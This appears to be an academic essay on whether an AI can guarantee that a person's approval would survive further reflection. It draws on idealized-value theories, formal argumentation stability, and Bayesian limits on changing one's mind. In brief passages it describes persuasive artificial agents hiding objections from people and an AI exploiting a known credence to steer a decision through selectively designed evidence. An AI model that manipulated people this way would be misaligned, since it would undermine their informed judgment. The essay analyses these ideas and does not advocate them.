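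In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that a single advisor could have all the relevant information. An advisor who compares possible lives must know what each would be like from the inside, and what some lives are like depends on not knowing the others. Part of what it is like to spend a whole life in an Amish community is never having lived any other way, so someone who remembers ten years in Manhattan can't learn what that life is like by joining. The advisor could try the lives one after another, but each would affect how the advisor experienced the next, so order would matter again. The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel questions whether these memories would give the advisor a single point of view from which to rank the lives.

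In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) argues that how a life looks depends partly on the character of the person looking at it. To appreciate every possible life, a fully informed version of someone, acting as their advisor, might need traits that cannot coexist in one person. Even if the advisor did acquire them all, it might be so unlike the original person that they would have no particular reason to take its advice.

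These objections are strongest when someone is choosing a whole way of life. The engineer's problem seems more manageable, because the engineer could spend a month in the village and another with families who have lost someone on the highway without becoming a different person. But an advisor who knows only some things is no longer fully informed, so somebody has to decide what the advisor should learn and in which order.

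### Extrapolating what people want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed building an AI around a similar idea. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) uses the example of someone who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should hand over box B. Similarly, a powerful AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would act only where these wishes agreed.

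Yudkowsky expected that reflection would not always lead to a single answer. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable and "muddle" for cases where they contradict one another. He also wanted it to be easier to block an apparent agreement than to establish one.

The improvements Yudkowsky lists could lead to different conclusions. Knowing more about accident statistics might lead the engineer to favor the highway, while becoming the more compassionate person they wish they were might lead them to side with the villagers. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should extrapolate our wishes in the way we would wish, which leaves the choice of procedure to the people whose wishes are being extrapolated.

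Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, explains why returning the choice does not settle it. He discusses idealizing subjectivism, the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. This had been roughly his own best guess, but he sees problems of circularity, indeterminacy and what he calls passivity. As an example of indeterminacy, one version of the engineer might study philosophy for a century, another might meditate, and a third might become far more intelligent than any human. They may disagree about the bridge and about which procedure was best. We can't ask the idealized engineer to resolve this, because we don't yet know which of them that is. Looking for the procedure that leads to the best values would be circular, because we would have to know which values were best in order to recognize it.

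People can still make mistakes on this view. The person who asks for box A is wrong about how to get the diamond, whatever their idealized self would think about diamonds. But Carlsmith denies that an idealized self can be the final authority on what to value, at least without strong empirical assumptions. If every sensible procedure led to the same values, it would hardly matter which one we chose. Otherwise the choice is partly up to us, and he objects to passively waiting for the ideal self to make it. He thinks we can't spend forever approximating the person we would become, and often have to decide now who to be.

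### Choosing a procedure by present endorsement

If it is up to us how to reflect, we could choose a procedure using the judgment we have today. The engineer may trust a year of reading and conversation but not a course of hypnosis or a year alone with a persuasive AI. The AI would then predict the result of the procedure the engineer endorses today. This stops the regress, since what the engineer endorses today is a fact about an actual person.

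It helps if people will endorse a procedure whose result they may dislike. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports a 2022 survey by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe of about 1,000 online workers in the United States, who were not a nationally representative sample. The respondents disagreed sharply about particular moral questions. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that abortion early in pregnancy is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

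Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then asked whether certain discoveries would change people's minds. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said that strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious would make no difference. More than 80% of respondents thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change their mind on a moral belief within ten years. These are predictions, and people may be poor judges of how they would react to real evidence. Those who said evidence of consciousness would make no difference were also not necessarily being stubborn, since their view may rest on a woman's right to control her own body rather than on the fetus being unconscious. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to reduce this problem by first asking people to say in their own words what mattered to them.

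The same respondents were far more flexible about procedures. They rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy, including democracy, thinking for a long time and a debate between well-intentioned experts. They also rated them for an imagined future in which everyone is highly intelligent, well educated and well-meaning. Even when asked to assume that a procedure in this future would contradict their own view on abortion, they still rated every procedure positively on average, except consulting friends and family.

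This evidence is limited because survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked, and most of these respondents expected the procedures to move society toward their own views. In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that changing the wording made little difference, but that support fell when the decision-makers had different political or moral views from the respondent's. Support also fell considerably when benevolent AIs replaced the benevolent humans in an otherwise identical description. The engineer may therefore endorse the procedure but still not accept the AI's prediction of where their reflection would lead.

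People can also accept a policy without coming to believe in it. Someone who loses a vote on abortion may obey the law and still think it wrong. Support for democracy as a way to set policy therefore doesn't show that the losing side would endorse the result on reflection.

Most of these respondents endorsed several procedures, and choosing by present endorsement also doesn't settle what to do when those procedures lead to different answers. A person's endorsement of a procedure can itself change under further arguments. The engineer might trust a year of reading until someone points out that the reading list contains nothing by people who live in villages.

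### Acting only on what the procedures share

A more cautious policy counts an answer as settled only if every acceptable way for the engineer to reflect leads to it. Perhaps every acceptable way of reflecting would lead the engineer to condemn falsifying the inspection report. The AI could then refuse to falsify it, even if it had no idea whether reflection would favor the bridge or the highway. Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes agree before the AI acts on them is a version of this policy, applied to everyone at once.

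It is hard to decide which procedures belong in P. Adding one can unsettle a settled question but can never settle a new one. Later simulations with Beisbart and colleagues' model tried every possible set of starting commitments in 30 networks. Reflection typically reduced several hundred starting points to about 22 endpoints. Yet in every network, each sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another, so nothing would be settled if every starting point counted as acceptable. Reflection from a fixed starting point, with only random tie-breaks left to vary, almost always ruled something out. In just 8 of 30,879 such cases was every sentence accepted at one possible endpoint and rejected at another. This is encouraging for the engineer, who has a particular starting point, but a city full of people has no single starting point.

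If P is very narrow, however, choosing P may also determine the answer. For example, a committee that allowed only procedures beginning with a study of accident statistics could bias the result toward the highway without arguing for it.

The policy also doesn't cover what the AI should do about questions that remain unsettled. The AI could leave the budget alone, but if the money expires in December, neither the villagers' dangerous bridge nor the potholed highway will be repaired. It could ask the city council to vote, which most people would probably consider fair. The council's decision would give the engineer a reason to go ahead with the chosen project, but not necessarily a reason to think the council chose correctly.

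## Guaranteed verdicts in formal models of argument

An AI could prove that the engineer's approval would survive further arguments if it had a complete list of the arguments anyone might make and knew exactly how the engineer would combine them. Researchers in formal argumentation, a field between logic and computer science, work with models in which both conditions hold by definition. A program can check whether a judgment survives in these models, sometimes within milliseconds. Whether the result applies to a real engineer depends on how closely the two conditions hold outside the model.

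### Argumentation frameworks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed leaving aside the content of arguments and recording only which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair ⟨X, R⟩, where X is a set of arguments and R is a set of ordered pairs (a, b), each meaning that a attacks b. The bridge example starts with three arguments:

- C: the inspection found cracks, so the city should replace the bridge.
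- M: the inspection instrument was miscalibrated, so its readings don't show that there are cracks.
- S: a second instrument agreed, so miscalibration doesn't explain the readings.

M attacks C, and S attacks M. Dung's definitions pick out the sets of arguments that someone could reasonably hold together. Let E be a set of arguments from X. Then:

- E is conflict-free if no member of E attacks a member of E.
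- E defends an argument a if, for every argument that attacks a, some member of E attacks that attacker.
- E is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- E is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.

The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. Every framework has exactly one, though it may be empty.

In the bridge example, {C, M} is not conflict-free. {C} is conflict-free but not admissible, because M attacks C and C does not attack M. {S} is admissible but not complete, because it defends C but does not include C. The only complete set is {C, S}, so {C, S} is the grounded extension.

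*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) describes an easier way to find it. The method accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that the accepted ones attack, removes both groups from the graph, and repeats. In the bridge example, this reinstates C, just as Pollock's rules did. Accepted arguments are "in", rejected arguments are "out", and the rest are undecided.

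The arguments of Pollock's two witnesses, who disagree about the rain, attack each other, so the procedure cannot start. The grounded extension is empty and both arguments are undecided. A bolder approach uses preferred extensions, which are admissible sets not contained in any larger admissible set. The rain example has two, one for each witness. The rest of the bridge example uses the grounded extension because it is the cautious choice. The engineer in the model approves replacement exactly when C is in.

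### Stability in a fixed universe

In *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, Mailly and Rossit (2020) ask when an argument's status can no longer change. They assume a finite universe of all the arguments that could ever come up and the attacks between them. A future framework keeps every argument made so far and adds some, all or none of the rest. The current framework is stable with respect to an argument if that argument is accepted in every future framework or in none.

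Suppose U contains one argument that the engineer has not heard:

- B: both instruments came from a faulty batch, so their agreement proves nothing.

B attacks S. If nobody mentions the batch, C stays in. If somebody does, B is in, S is out, M is back in and C is out. The approval is therefore not stable.

Now add a reply to the universe:

- T: the manufacturer tested the batch and found no fault.

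T attacks B, but its effect depends on whether anyone has stated it. While T is only a possible reply, there are four futures, and C is out in the one where somebody raises B and nobody replies with T. The approval is therefore recoverable but not stable. If the AI mentions the test in advance, T joins X and only two futures remain. C is in whether or not anyone raises B, so the approval is stable.

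It stays stable only as long as U does not change. Suppose someone realizes that the laboratory that tested the batch may have used a faulty reference block. This new argument, L, attacks T. Raising L alone changes nothing, because nobody has raised B, the objection that T answers. Raising B alone changes nothing either, because T answers it. But if someone raises both, L defeats T, B defeats S, and C is out again, so the approval is now resistant but does not survive.

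In a framework, the order in which people make their arguments doesn't matter. Ten unheard arguments can come up in almost ten million sequences of any length, but they form only 1,024 sets, including the empty one. This makes the model much easier to check than a person, but only because it assumes away the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers.

### Incomplete frameworks

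Mailly and Rossit turn the question of stability into one that other researchers had already studied. An incomplete argumentation framework contains some arguments and attacks that are certainly present and others that may or may not be. Deciding whether each uncertain element is present produces an ordinary framework, called a completion. Mailly (2020) explains in *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that n uncertain elements give at most 2ⁿ completions. The number can be lower because an attack can't be present if one of its two arguments is absent.

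An argument is necessarily accepted if every completion accepts it, and possibly accepted if at least one does. The test for stability treats the arguments people have already made as certain and the rest of U as uncertain, so the completions are exactly the future frameworks. An argument's status is stable if the argument is either necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted.

For an approval, the only open question is whether the argument is necessarily accepted, meaning accepted in every possible future. An argument accepted today is already accepted in at least one, because the current framework counts as one of its own possible futures. Before anyone mentioned the batch test, C was possibly but not necessarily accepted.

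### How hard the check is

Finding the grounded extension of a single framework is quick. The difficulty is the number of futures, which doubles with each unheard argument. Twenty unheard arguments give more than a million futures.

Mailly and Rossit gave only bounds on the difficulty of checking stability. For the grounded extension, they showed that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, and that it belongs to the class coNP. A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here that proof would be a list of further arguments that changes the status, but a "yes" may have no short proof.

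*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* shows that deciding whether an argument will stay in the grounded extension is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. This is a milder form of the asymmetry that arises when an AI experiments on the engineer, because in a finite universe of arguments, confirming survival is possible but can take a lot of computation.

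The exact results also narrow the bounds for deciding whether an argument will always belong to at least one preferred extension, and for deciding whether it will always belong to all of them. Mailly and Rossit's upper bounds for these questions were two levels above coNP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. Both questions are complete for Π₂ᵖ, one level above coNP. This level is typical of questions of the form "for every x, is there a y?", such as "whatever else people say, will there be some defensible position that includes C?"

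All these results describe the worst case. The particular frameworks that people build may be much easier.

### The Dutch police's fraud-intake system

The Dutch police have used a stability check since September 2019. Every year they receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud, many of which leave out important facts, such as whether the buyer paid. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes the system the police built to collect the missing facts.

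In one of Odekerken's examples, John pays for a bicycle, receives a tracking code and waits three days, but no bicycle arrives. These facts support an argument that he is a victim of fraud. But if the postal company is on strike, the bicycle may still come, which attacks the argument.

The citizen first describes the complaint in their own words. Software picks out facts such as "the complainant paid", and the citizen corrects any mistakes. The system then builds arguments from these facts and 43 rules, which experts based on the Dutch legal definition of fraud and on police policy. It checks whether any further answer could change its advice. If so, it asks the highest-priority question that could still do so, then checks again. Otherwise it stops and advises the citizen whether to file a complaint.

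The system can ask about 15 facts. Each can be true, false or still unknown, which would give 14,348,907 combinations. But some facts rule out others (someone who never ordered a package can't have received a fake proof of delivery), which leaves 5,443,200.

The system avoids going through these combinations by using a fast check that works upward from the facts through the rules, tracking which statuses each conclusion could still reach. The check is sound, meaning that any conclusion it reports as stable is stable, so the system never stops asking questions too early. It is also incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to recognize a stable conclusion, and the citizen then has to answer an unnecessary question. Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*, identify conditions under which the check recognizes every stable conclusion.

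On 160,000 sets of facts generated for the police rules, the check took 1.7 milliseconds on average. In a separate test on artificial sets of rules, it missed 69 of 117,521 stable statements. Odekerken later compared it with an exact method that uses a general-purpose logic solver, and the exact method was faster. On the largest artificial cases, with 1,000 statements, the exact method took about a tenth of a second on average, compared with three tenths for the original check. It slowed to almost a minute when some rules took priority over others, but the police rules have no such priorities. So the problem's theoretical difficulty hardly matters for a system of this size.

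### Which missing arguments matter

When a verdict isn't yet stable, an AI needs to know which uncertain arguments are worth investigating. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* calls an uncertain argument relevant if the verdict depends on it under at least one way of settling everything else.

In the earlier example, at the point where the engineer has heard C, M and S, the universe also contains B (the faulty batch) and T (the batch test). T is relevant because, if somebody raises B, whether C stays in depends on T. B is relevant too because, if nobody mentions T, whether C stays in depends on B. Once the AI has stated T, B is no longer relevant, since C is in with or without it.

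A verdict is stable exactly when no uncertain element is relevant to it. If two futures gave different verdicts, we could turn one into the other by adding or removing one element at a time. The verdict would have to flip at some step, and the element changed at that step would be relevant. An AI could therefore ignore any number of irrelevant objections without weakening the guarantee. But it would have to identify them first, and deciding whether an argument is relevant under the grounded extension is NP-complete.

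Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, ask whether a particular set of arguments will keep its status, for example by remaining admissible, which is often an easier question. They can find the relevant elements in polynomial time for admissible and complete sets, but they have no such method for the grounded extension. They also define a stricter notion, strong relevance, for elements that must be settled in a particular way to reach stability.

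The easier question, about one particular defense, can get a fast "no" even though a slightly larger defense would succeed. In the bridge example, suppose the AI defends its recommendation with the set {C, S}. Neither member attacks B, so the set is admissible only if B is never raised. The absence of B is therefore strongly relevant, and T can't help because it isn't part of the set. If the question is only whether C stays in, either ruling out the faulty batch or mentioning the test would secure it.

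### A closed list of possible arguments

Suppose U is not fixed, and someone could always think of a new objection to any argument, with no reply available. Then one more objection could overturn anything the engineer accepts. New objections to everything that attacks a rejected argument could also bring it back, unless it attacks itself. So any guarantee that an approval will last depends on a claim that certain unanswered objections do not exist.

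In the police system, that claim is partly true because the police set the rules. They decide which facts bear on whether they will take a complaint, so they can list them all. The system also treats the complainant's answers as facts that no argument can attack. If a complainant lies about having paid, the advice can be wrong even though it is stable.

Even this list can turn out to be incomplete. Human analysts review the submitted complaints, and their decisions agree with the system's advice about 85% of the time. Odekerken attributes some of the disagreement to analysts deciding later, when they know more. By then, the police may have investigated the web shop because of other complaints and found it fraudulent. The citizen could not have supplied that information, so an analyst can overturn the system's advice even when asking the citizen more questions would not have changed it.

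The rules can change as well. The police recently extended them to cover attempted fraud, where the buyer realizes in time that the seller won't deliver and doesn't pay. The new rules could reverse a verdict of no fraud that might previously have been stable for a buyer who hadn't paid. The experts also had trouble deciding which objections should carry over. Not having waited long enough counts against a complaint of fraud, but they found it hard to say whether it should also count against a complaint of attempted fraud.

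An agent can choose badly if it relies on a mistaken list of the arguments that may still come up. Mailly and Rossit give an example in which two agents negotiate over three offers. The second agent's favorite offer faces three objections. It can answer one of them, but the same answer would weaken the case for its second choice. The agent works out from its list that no further arguments could make its favorite acceptable, so it should withhold the answer and propose its second choice immediately. If the list had left out an argument that could successfully defend the favorite, the agent would have given up that offer unnecessarily.

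Mailly and Rossit concede that assuming a fully known universe is sometimes too strong, and suggest allowing attacks to be uncertain too. This helps when everyone knows about the batch test but nobody is sure whether it answers the objection, though it doesn't cover objections nobody has thought of. An AI could try to estimate how many of those remain, but an estimate would not restore the proof. Debate protocols instead have an opposing AI search for objections, and their proven guarantees depend on different assumptions.

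No authority can close the list of arguments about the bridge. If the city adopted a regulation naming the only permitted grounds for keeping an old bridge, an approval might be stable under that regulation, but the engineer could still learn something else about the steel and regret the approval.

### A judge who follows the rules

The model also assumes that the engineer accepts exactly the arguments that count as accepted under the rules. So once S has defeated M, the engineer should accept C as readily as if nobody had ever raised M. Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people reason this way.

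The researchers approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and gave them short arguments about everyday subjects. One began with the claim that Alex's car battery is not working, so the car will halt. The objection was that the battery had been changed that day, so it was working. The reply was that the garage had been closed that day, so the battery had not been changed. At each of the three stages, participants rated the original conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

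Averaged over six sets of arguments, people's confidence was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply. The reply restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost after the objection. Reinstatement therefore raised people's confidence, but they were still less confident in an argument that had been attacked and defended than in one that had never been attacked.

The original arguments didn't fully recover, even though the replies to the objections seem to have worked, at least on average. Rahwan and colleagues asked 18 other people about the objections separately from the original arguments. Their confidence in the objections' conclusions fell from 5.1 to 4.1 when they also saw the replies. On this scale 4 means "as false as true", which is about where someone should end up after losing their reason to believe a conclusion.

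Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection leads people to consider others. If so, the participants were behaving sensibly. They allowed for arguments they hadn't heard, and one objection was evidence that there might be more.

Later experiments give this explanation little support. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen first repeated the original study online. Among the 103 people who finished, average confidence was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the objection and reply, so confidence again failed to recover fully, though the gap was smaller than in the original study. They then showed another group all three arguments at once, expecting higher ratings because no objection would surprise them. The average was 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21 in the first group. A third group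 began by reading general statements that made the possible objections obvious. This should have lowered their initial confidence, but they gave higher ratings both before the objection and after the reply, and their confidence still dropped from the first rating to the second.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that people may instead have been following the rules on a different graph. The experimenters assumed that the reply attacks the objection but not the other way around. A participant could reasonably think that "the battery was changed today" and "the battery was not changed today" attack each other. In that case the grounded extension contains none of the three arguments, and someone who follows the rules should be less confident in the original conclusion. Most of us would probably find it hard to say which reading we had in mind.

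An AI could allow for this by using a richer kind of framework that Mailly defines, in which two arguments certainly conflict but the direction of the attack is unknown. Either one may attack the other, or they may attack each other. Suppose the engineer has heard about the batch test, and the AI isn't sure how they would weigh it against the claim that the batch was faulty. If T attacks B, the approval survives. If B attacks T, the engineer withdraws it. If they attack each other, C is undecided. An approval that was stable under one reading is no longer stable once the AI allows for all three. Mailly shows that this extra uncertainty doesn't raise the complexity class of the standard questions, but fewer verdicts will pass the test.

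People may also not follow the rules. In a second experiment, Rahwan and colleagues gave some of their 47 participants two replies that contradicted each other. The original argument was that Cody doesn't fly and so can't escape by flying. The objection was that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. One reply said that Cody is a rabbit and the other that Cody is a cat, so either way Cody is not a bird. The grounded extension contains neither reply, so the original argument is not accepted. Each preferred extension contains one of the replies, so under preferred extensions the original argument is accepted. These participants regained about as much confidence in the original argument as those who heard a single reply. With so few people the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that an AI using the grounded extension would sometimes predict the wrong verdict.

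None of this shows that the rules are wrong about which conclusions the arguments support. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people also reason badly about probabilities, and nobody thinks that refutes probability theory. But whether a verdict survives depends on what the engineer would say. A rating of 5.2 is still on the "true" side of the scale, so someone who gave it would probably keep their verdict if they only had to choose between yes and no. An engineer who wanted to be nearly certain before demolishing a bridge might not keep it. The experiments also stopped after one objection to each argument. If every objection took away a little confidence even after a good reply, an opponent could eventually get the engineer to abandon the verdict using only answerable objections.

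Rahwan and colleagues conclude that artificial agents that want to persuade people should avoid discussions that may reveal an objection, even when the agent has a reply ready. In the bridge example, the AI makes the approval stable by doing the opposite. It mentions the batch test before anyone asks, which tells the engineer that there was a reason to test the batch.

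## What probability theory implies about future changes of mind

Formal argumentation can guarantee a verdict only with a complete list of the arguments that might come up. Even without such a list, probability theory can limit how often people change their minds, provided that they reason in a particular way. Suppose the engineer's credence (degree of confidence, expressed as a probability) that the bridge has dangerous cracks is 95%, and the engineer will withdraw approval if it falls to 50%. Suppose also that the engineer is a Bayesian, meaning that their credences obey the laws of probability and that, when they learn something new, they update their credence in a claim to its probability given the new information. Then the 95% by itself limits how likely the engineer is to withdraw approval.

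### Expected future credence

Let H be the claim that the bridge has dangerous cracks, and let E be the claim that it will fail tomorrow's load test. The laws of probability require that

P(H) = P(H | E)·P(E) + P(H | not E)·P(not E).

The left side is the engineer's credence today. P(H | E) is what it will be tomorrow if the bridge fails the test, and P(H | not E) is what it will be if the bridge passes. The right side is the average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, the engineer might think the bridge has an 80% chance of failing the test, which would raise their credence to 99%, and a 20% chance of passing, which would lower it to 79%. The weighted average is 95%, which is their credence today.

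A Bayesian's probability for a claim is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this property with a murder mystery. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will convince you that Miss Scarlet did it, you must already believe that she did. Similarly, a Bayesian engineer can't be 95% confident in the cracks today and expect to be 40% confident by Friday.

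The engineer can still think a large drop is possible, but must consider it unlikely. A credence of 95% can rise by at most five points, so many small rises have to balance each large drop.

### The chance of ever falling to 50%

The French mathematician Jean Ville worked out how rare. According to *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020), the result goes back to his 1939 doctoral thesis. Let Y be a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value never rises. Then for any level a,

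P(Y ever reaches a) ≤ E[Y₀] / a,

where E[Y₀] is its expected value at the start.

Here Y is the engineer's doubt, which is one minus their credence in the cracks. It starts at 0.05, and approval ends if it reaches 0.5. The chance that it ever reaches 0.5 is at most 0.05/0.5, or 10%. If the engineer starts out 99% confident, the chance is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

*SCARCE* (2026) gives a version of the proof. Suppose the engineer will hear at most N arguments and will stop listening as soon as their doubt reaches 0.5. Stopping early doesn't change the average, so the expected doubt when the engineer stops is still 0.05. Let q be the chance that the doubt has reached 0.5 by then. Those cases contribute at least 0.5q to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So 0.5q is at most 0.05, and q is at most 10%. Since this is true for every N, it is also true if the arguments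 never end.

There is at most a 10% chance that the engineer's confidence will be at or below 50% next June, and the same is true of any other date. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it will be that low on at least one date, however many dates there are, is also at most 10%.

The limit is much weaker if approval requires more than 50% confidence. An engineer who is 95% confident but won't approve demolishing a bridge at below 90% confidence has up to a 50% chance (0.05/0.1) of withdrawing approval at some point. Even if the engineer is 99% confident, the chance could be as high as 10%.

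Some of these reversals would be corrections. If the engineer's credences are accurate, the cracks are real in at most half of the cases where their credence falls to 50%. So if the engineer starts at 95%, there is at most a 5% chance that the cracks are real and the engineer's credence still falls to 50%.

All this is average-case assurance, with each argument weighted by how likely the engineer thinks it is to come up.

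### A persuader who controls the evidence

An opponent who chooses the evidence can't exceed Ville's limit against a Bayesian who understands how the opponent chose it, but may be able to reach it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 30% credence in guilt and convicts if that credence reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the outcome fully and honestly.

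The judge would always acquit if the investigation revealed nothing, and would convict 30% of the time if it revealed the whole truth. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows that an implicated defendant has only a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. Ville's inequality gives the same number, since 0.3/0.5 is 60%.

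The judge in this example makes no mistake and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the martingale property is the only limit Bayesian reasoning places on persuasion. If a set of final credences averages to the starting one, some investigation produces it.

The same method works against the engineer. Suppose a contractor wants to stop the replacement and can design an inquiry into the bridge. Out of 1,000 bridges that the engineer is 95% confident have dangerous cracks, 950 have them and 50 don't. The contractor's inquiry returns "doubtful" for all 50 sound bridges and for 50 of the cracked ones. A "doubtful" result lowers the engineer's confidence to 50%, so the engineer withdraws approval for exactly 10% of the bridges.

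A real contractor would have trouble doing this so precisely. The best investigation leaves the judge exactly at the threshold, so a small error about their starting credence can make it fail. If the judge had started at 29% instead of 30%, a result pointing to guilt would have raised their credence only to about 49%, and they would have acquitted everybody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting credence. But an AI that has worked with the engineer for years might know the engineer's starting credence quite well.

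The 60% limit also depends on the prosecutor's legal duty to report everything. A prosecutor who could run ten tests and report only the most damaging one would exceed the limit if the judge thought it was the only test. Ville's limit likewise protects the engineer against selective reporting only if the engineer allows for that selection.

### Beliefs that move too much

Before relying on these limits, an AI would want evidence that the engineer updates roughly as a Bayesian does. It can test this without knowing whether any of the engineer's beliefs are correct. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, point out that a Bayesian who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be growing more certain. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in credence, and uncertainty at a credence of p as p(1 − p), which is highest at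 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

For example, suppose an observer wonders whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The observer's credence starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to zero and stays there, so the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 plus 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, is also 3/16.

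At 95% confidence the engineer's uncertainty is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the expected movement of their credence over the whole future is at most 0.0475. An engineer who drops to 40% and comes back to 95% has already moved by 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605. Movement is never negative, so it can't often be many times its average, and the chance of this much movement is at most 0.0475/0.605, or about 8%. The chance of two such swings is at most 4%. An AI watching this would have some reason to doubt that the engineer was updating correctly, although the engineer might just have met an unusual series of arguments.

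The reverse test doesn't work on a single record. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win the election unless they make a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises an observer's credence that the politician will win, and the squares of these small changes add up to almost nothing. The observer can therefore go from 50% to certainty with hardly any measured movement and still be a perfect Bayesian.

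With many records, the test can detect errors in both directions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so excess movement seems to be a fairly stable trait. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

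An AI could collect similar records of the engineer, but it would need many. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. If the engineer typically starts at 95% and updates correctly, reaching that total would take more than sixty decisions.

Passing the test also wouldn't prove that the engineer is a Bayesian, because the test detects only a tendency to drift toward 50% or away from it. Someone whose credence always went from 50% to 75% would pass, even though they would be violating the martingale property because they could have predicted the rise.

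### Stable probability and resilience

Ville's inequality treats all 90% credences alike and allows each a 20% chance of falling to half. Some are much safer than that. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, connects believing something with having a credence in it that stays high. His *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* defines a claim X as stable at threshold r if

P(X | Y) > r

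for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) puts this in words as a hypothesis that keeps its high probability given any information consistent with it.

Suppose the engineer considers three possibilities:

- The main girders have dangerous cracks (0.7).
- Only the cross-beams have dangerous cracks (0.2).
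- The bridge has no dangerous cracks (0.1).

The city should replace the bridge in the first two cases, so the engineer is 90% confident in replacement. Of all the news compatible with dangerous cracks, learning that the main girders are sound would lower that confidence most. It would leave a probability of 0.2 for replacement and 0.1 against, so the engineer's confidence would fall to 0.2/0.3, or 67%. That is still above one half, so the claim is stable at that threshold.

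Suppose the bridge has four cross-beams, and the engineer thinks that any problem in the cross-beams is in exactly one of them, with each equally likely. The 0.2 then splits into four possibilities of 0.05 each. The engineer could now learn that the main girders and three of the cross-beams are sound, which would leave 0.05 against 0.1, and the credence would fall to 33%. The claim is therefore no longer stable, even though the engineer's starting credence is still 0.9.

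A claim is stable at one half if each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it is false combined. For a claim with 90% credence to meet this condition, each possibility in which it is true must have a probability above 10%, so there can be at most eight of them.

If the bridge has dangerous cracks, a Bayesian engineer whose credence in them is stable would stay above 50% whatever true information they learned, and in whatever order, because everything true is compatible with the cracks. This is a probabilistic relative of Baltag and Smets's safe belief. If the bridge has no dangerous cracks, the engineer could learn this and rightly give up the belief.

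But the assurance is hard to get in realistic cases. The engineer learns many things from other people, so a model must separate the possibility that the girders are cracked and a colleague raises an objection from the possibility that they are cracked and the colleague says nothing. Adding a second colleague divides these possibilities again. Soon no single possibility has a probability above 0.1, so a 90% credence can't be stable. Leitgeb's condition is therefore useful mainly for simple questions with a few possible answers, or for claims that are almost certain.

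A less demanding idea is resilience, which the philosopher Skyrms (1977) introduced in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*. It measures how much a credence would change in response to evidence from a chosen list. If E ranges over the items on the list and their combinations, leaving out any that would settle the question by logic alone, the resilience of P(H) is

1 − max |P(H | E) − P(H)|.

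Two credences can be equal but differ greatly in resilience, as the entry *credal resilience* explains. Suppose coin A has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and nobody has ever tossed coin B. Your credence that the next toss will land heads may be 50% for both. If you then see each coin land heads four times in a row, your credence for coin A will hardly change, but your credence for coin B will rise to 83% if you initially considered every possible bias equally likely.

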